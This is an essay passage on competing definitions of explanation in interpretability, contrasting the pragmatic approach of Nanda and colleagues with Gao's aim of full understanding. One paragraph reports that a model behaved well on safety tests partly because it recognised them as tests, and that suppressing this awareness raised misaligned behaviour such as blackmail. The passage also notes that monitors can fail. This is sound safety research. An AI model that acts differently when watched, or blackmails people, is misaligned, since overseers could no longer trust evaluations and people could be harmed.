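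For the label "days of the week", one assumption might be that the test sentences that mention weekdays don't also tend to mention a related concept, such as timetables. Another might be that no other neuron compensates when this one is switched off. If such assumptions were listed, two researchers who disagreed about the label could work out whether they disagreed about the neuron or about the meaning of "explains", although the list would not make the label correct.

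### Usefulness or full understanding

Two posts published four days apart in December 2025 gave different purposes for interpretability, and each purpose requires a different kind of definition of an explanation.

The first came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe, then measuring progress toward it with a "proxy task", an objective test that researchers can run on today's models.

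Their own experience with sparse autoencoders persuaded them. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations, but could not tell how much a smaller error mattered. They learned more from tests with a practical outcome. For example, they tested their prediction that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false. They still find autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but no longer think the method justifies the amount of work the field has put into it.

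The main success story that Nanda and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on a set of safety tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not need anything close to a full explanation of the model. Autoencoder features did no better. Nanda and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that the direction also contained something related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour itself.

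This approach needs no general definition of an explanation. Someone who thinks they understand part of a network has to correctly predict what will happen when they change something. Nanda and colleagues add that the prediction should be about more than interpretability concepts. In their view, showing that a direction built from test-related prompts changes how often the model blackmails someone is stronger evidence than saying that a feature is causally meaningful and appears to represent awareness of being tested. Most neuron labels come with only the weaker kind of evidence, or less.

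They allow researchers to choose the proxy task after making a discovery. In one project they supervised, researchers found features that seemed to show whether a model knew anything about a named person or thing. The researchers chose their test only after finding the features. They turned the features up or down, which made the model invent facts when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Choosing the test late is fine if nobody knows how it will turn out, but it would be a problem if the researchers had tried ten tests and reported only the one that worked.

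Critics worry that this standard would exclude valuable research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be useful, especially within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that curiosity sometimes leads to breakthroughs, but think too many interpretability researchers already rely on it.

Another critic, in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the two goals can't easily coexist. Interpretability methods require more resources than methods that only look at a model's outputs, but have to beat them on the same task, so the work that survives will be whatever improved the metric, whether or not it produced understanding. The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which it says fails as a route to understanding because nobody can trace which part of an activation led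 to which statement, and as a monitoring tool because it can report thoughts the model never had.

In the second post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the older goal. He argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. He compares this understanding to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program and guessing from the results.

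Gao, who works at OpenAI, admits that he has no watertight definition of "full understanding". He thinks researchers can make progress with tests that are too hard for current methods. One test replaces a model's activations with those predicted from their explanations and checks that the model still performs as well. Another applies causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to start with weaker ones. He compares this to AI, which has progressed quickly even though people struggle to define general intelligence.

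The comparison only works if the weaker tests lead towards the stronger ones. Gao's evidence that they do is a set of circuits, each with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. A well-known 2022 circuit for a similarly complex behaviour used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. But Gao's team found the small circuits in models it had trained from scratch to have few connections. He expects the method to extend to existing models, but for now his best evidence for full understanding comes from these specially trained models rather than from analysing an ordinary finished network.

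One reply to Gao is that his goal may be impossible, because models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time wouldn't avoid this problem, because being certain of any answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao would accept answers that are well supported but not certain, it is unclear how his goal differs from the pragmatic one.

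The two posts differ less on neuron labels than on the field's future. Nanda and colleagues would accept the label "days of the week" as a starting point if it soon led to a prediction about what the model does. Gao would ask whether the activations predicted from the label could replace the real ones throughout the model without making the model worse. Both could count finding the label as research, but neither would accept the label's simulation score as the result.
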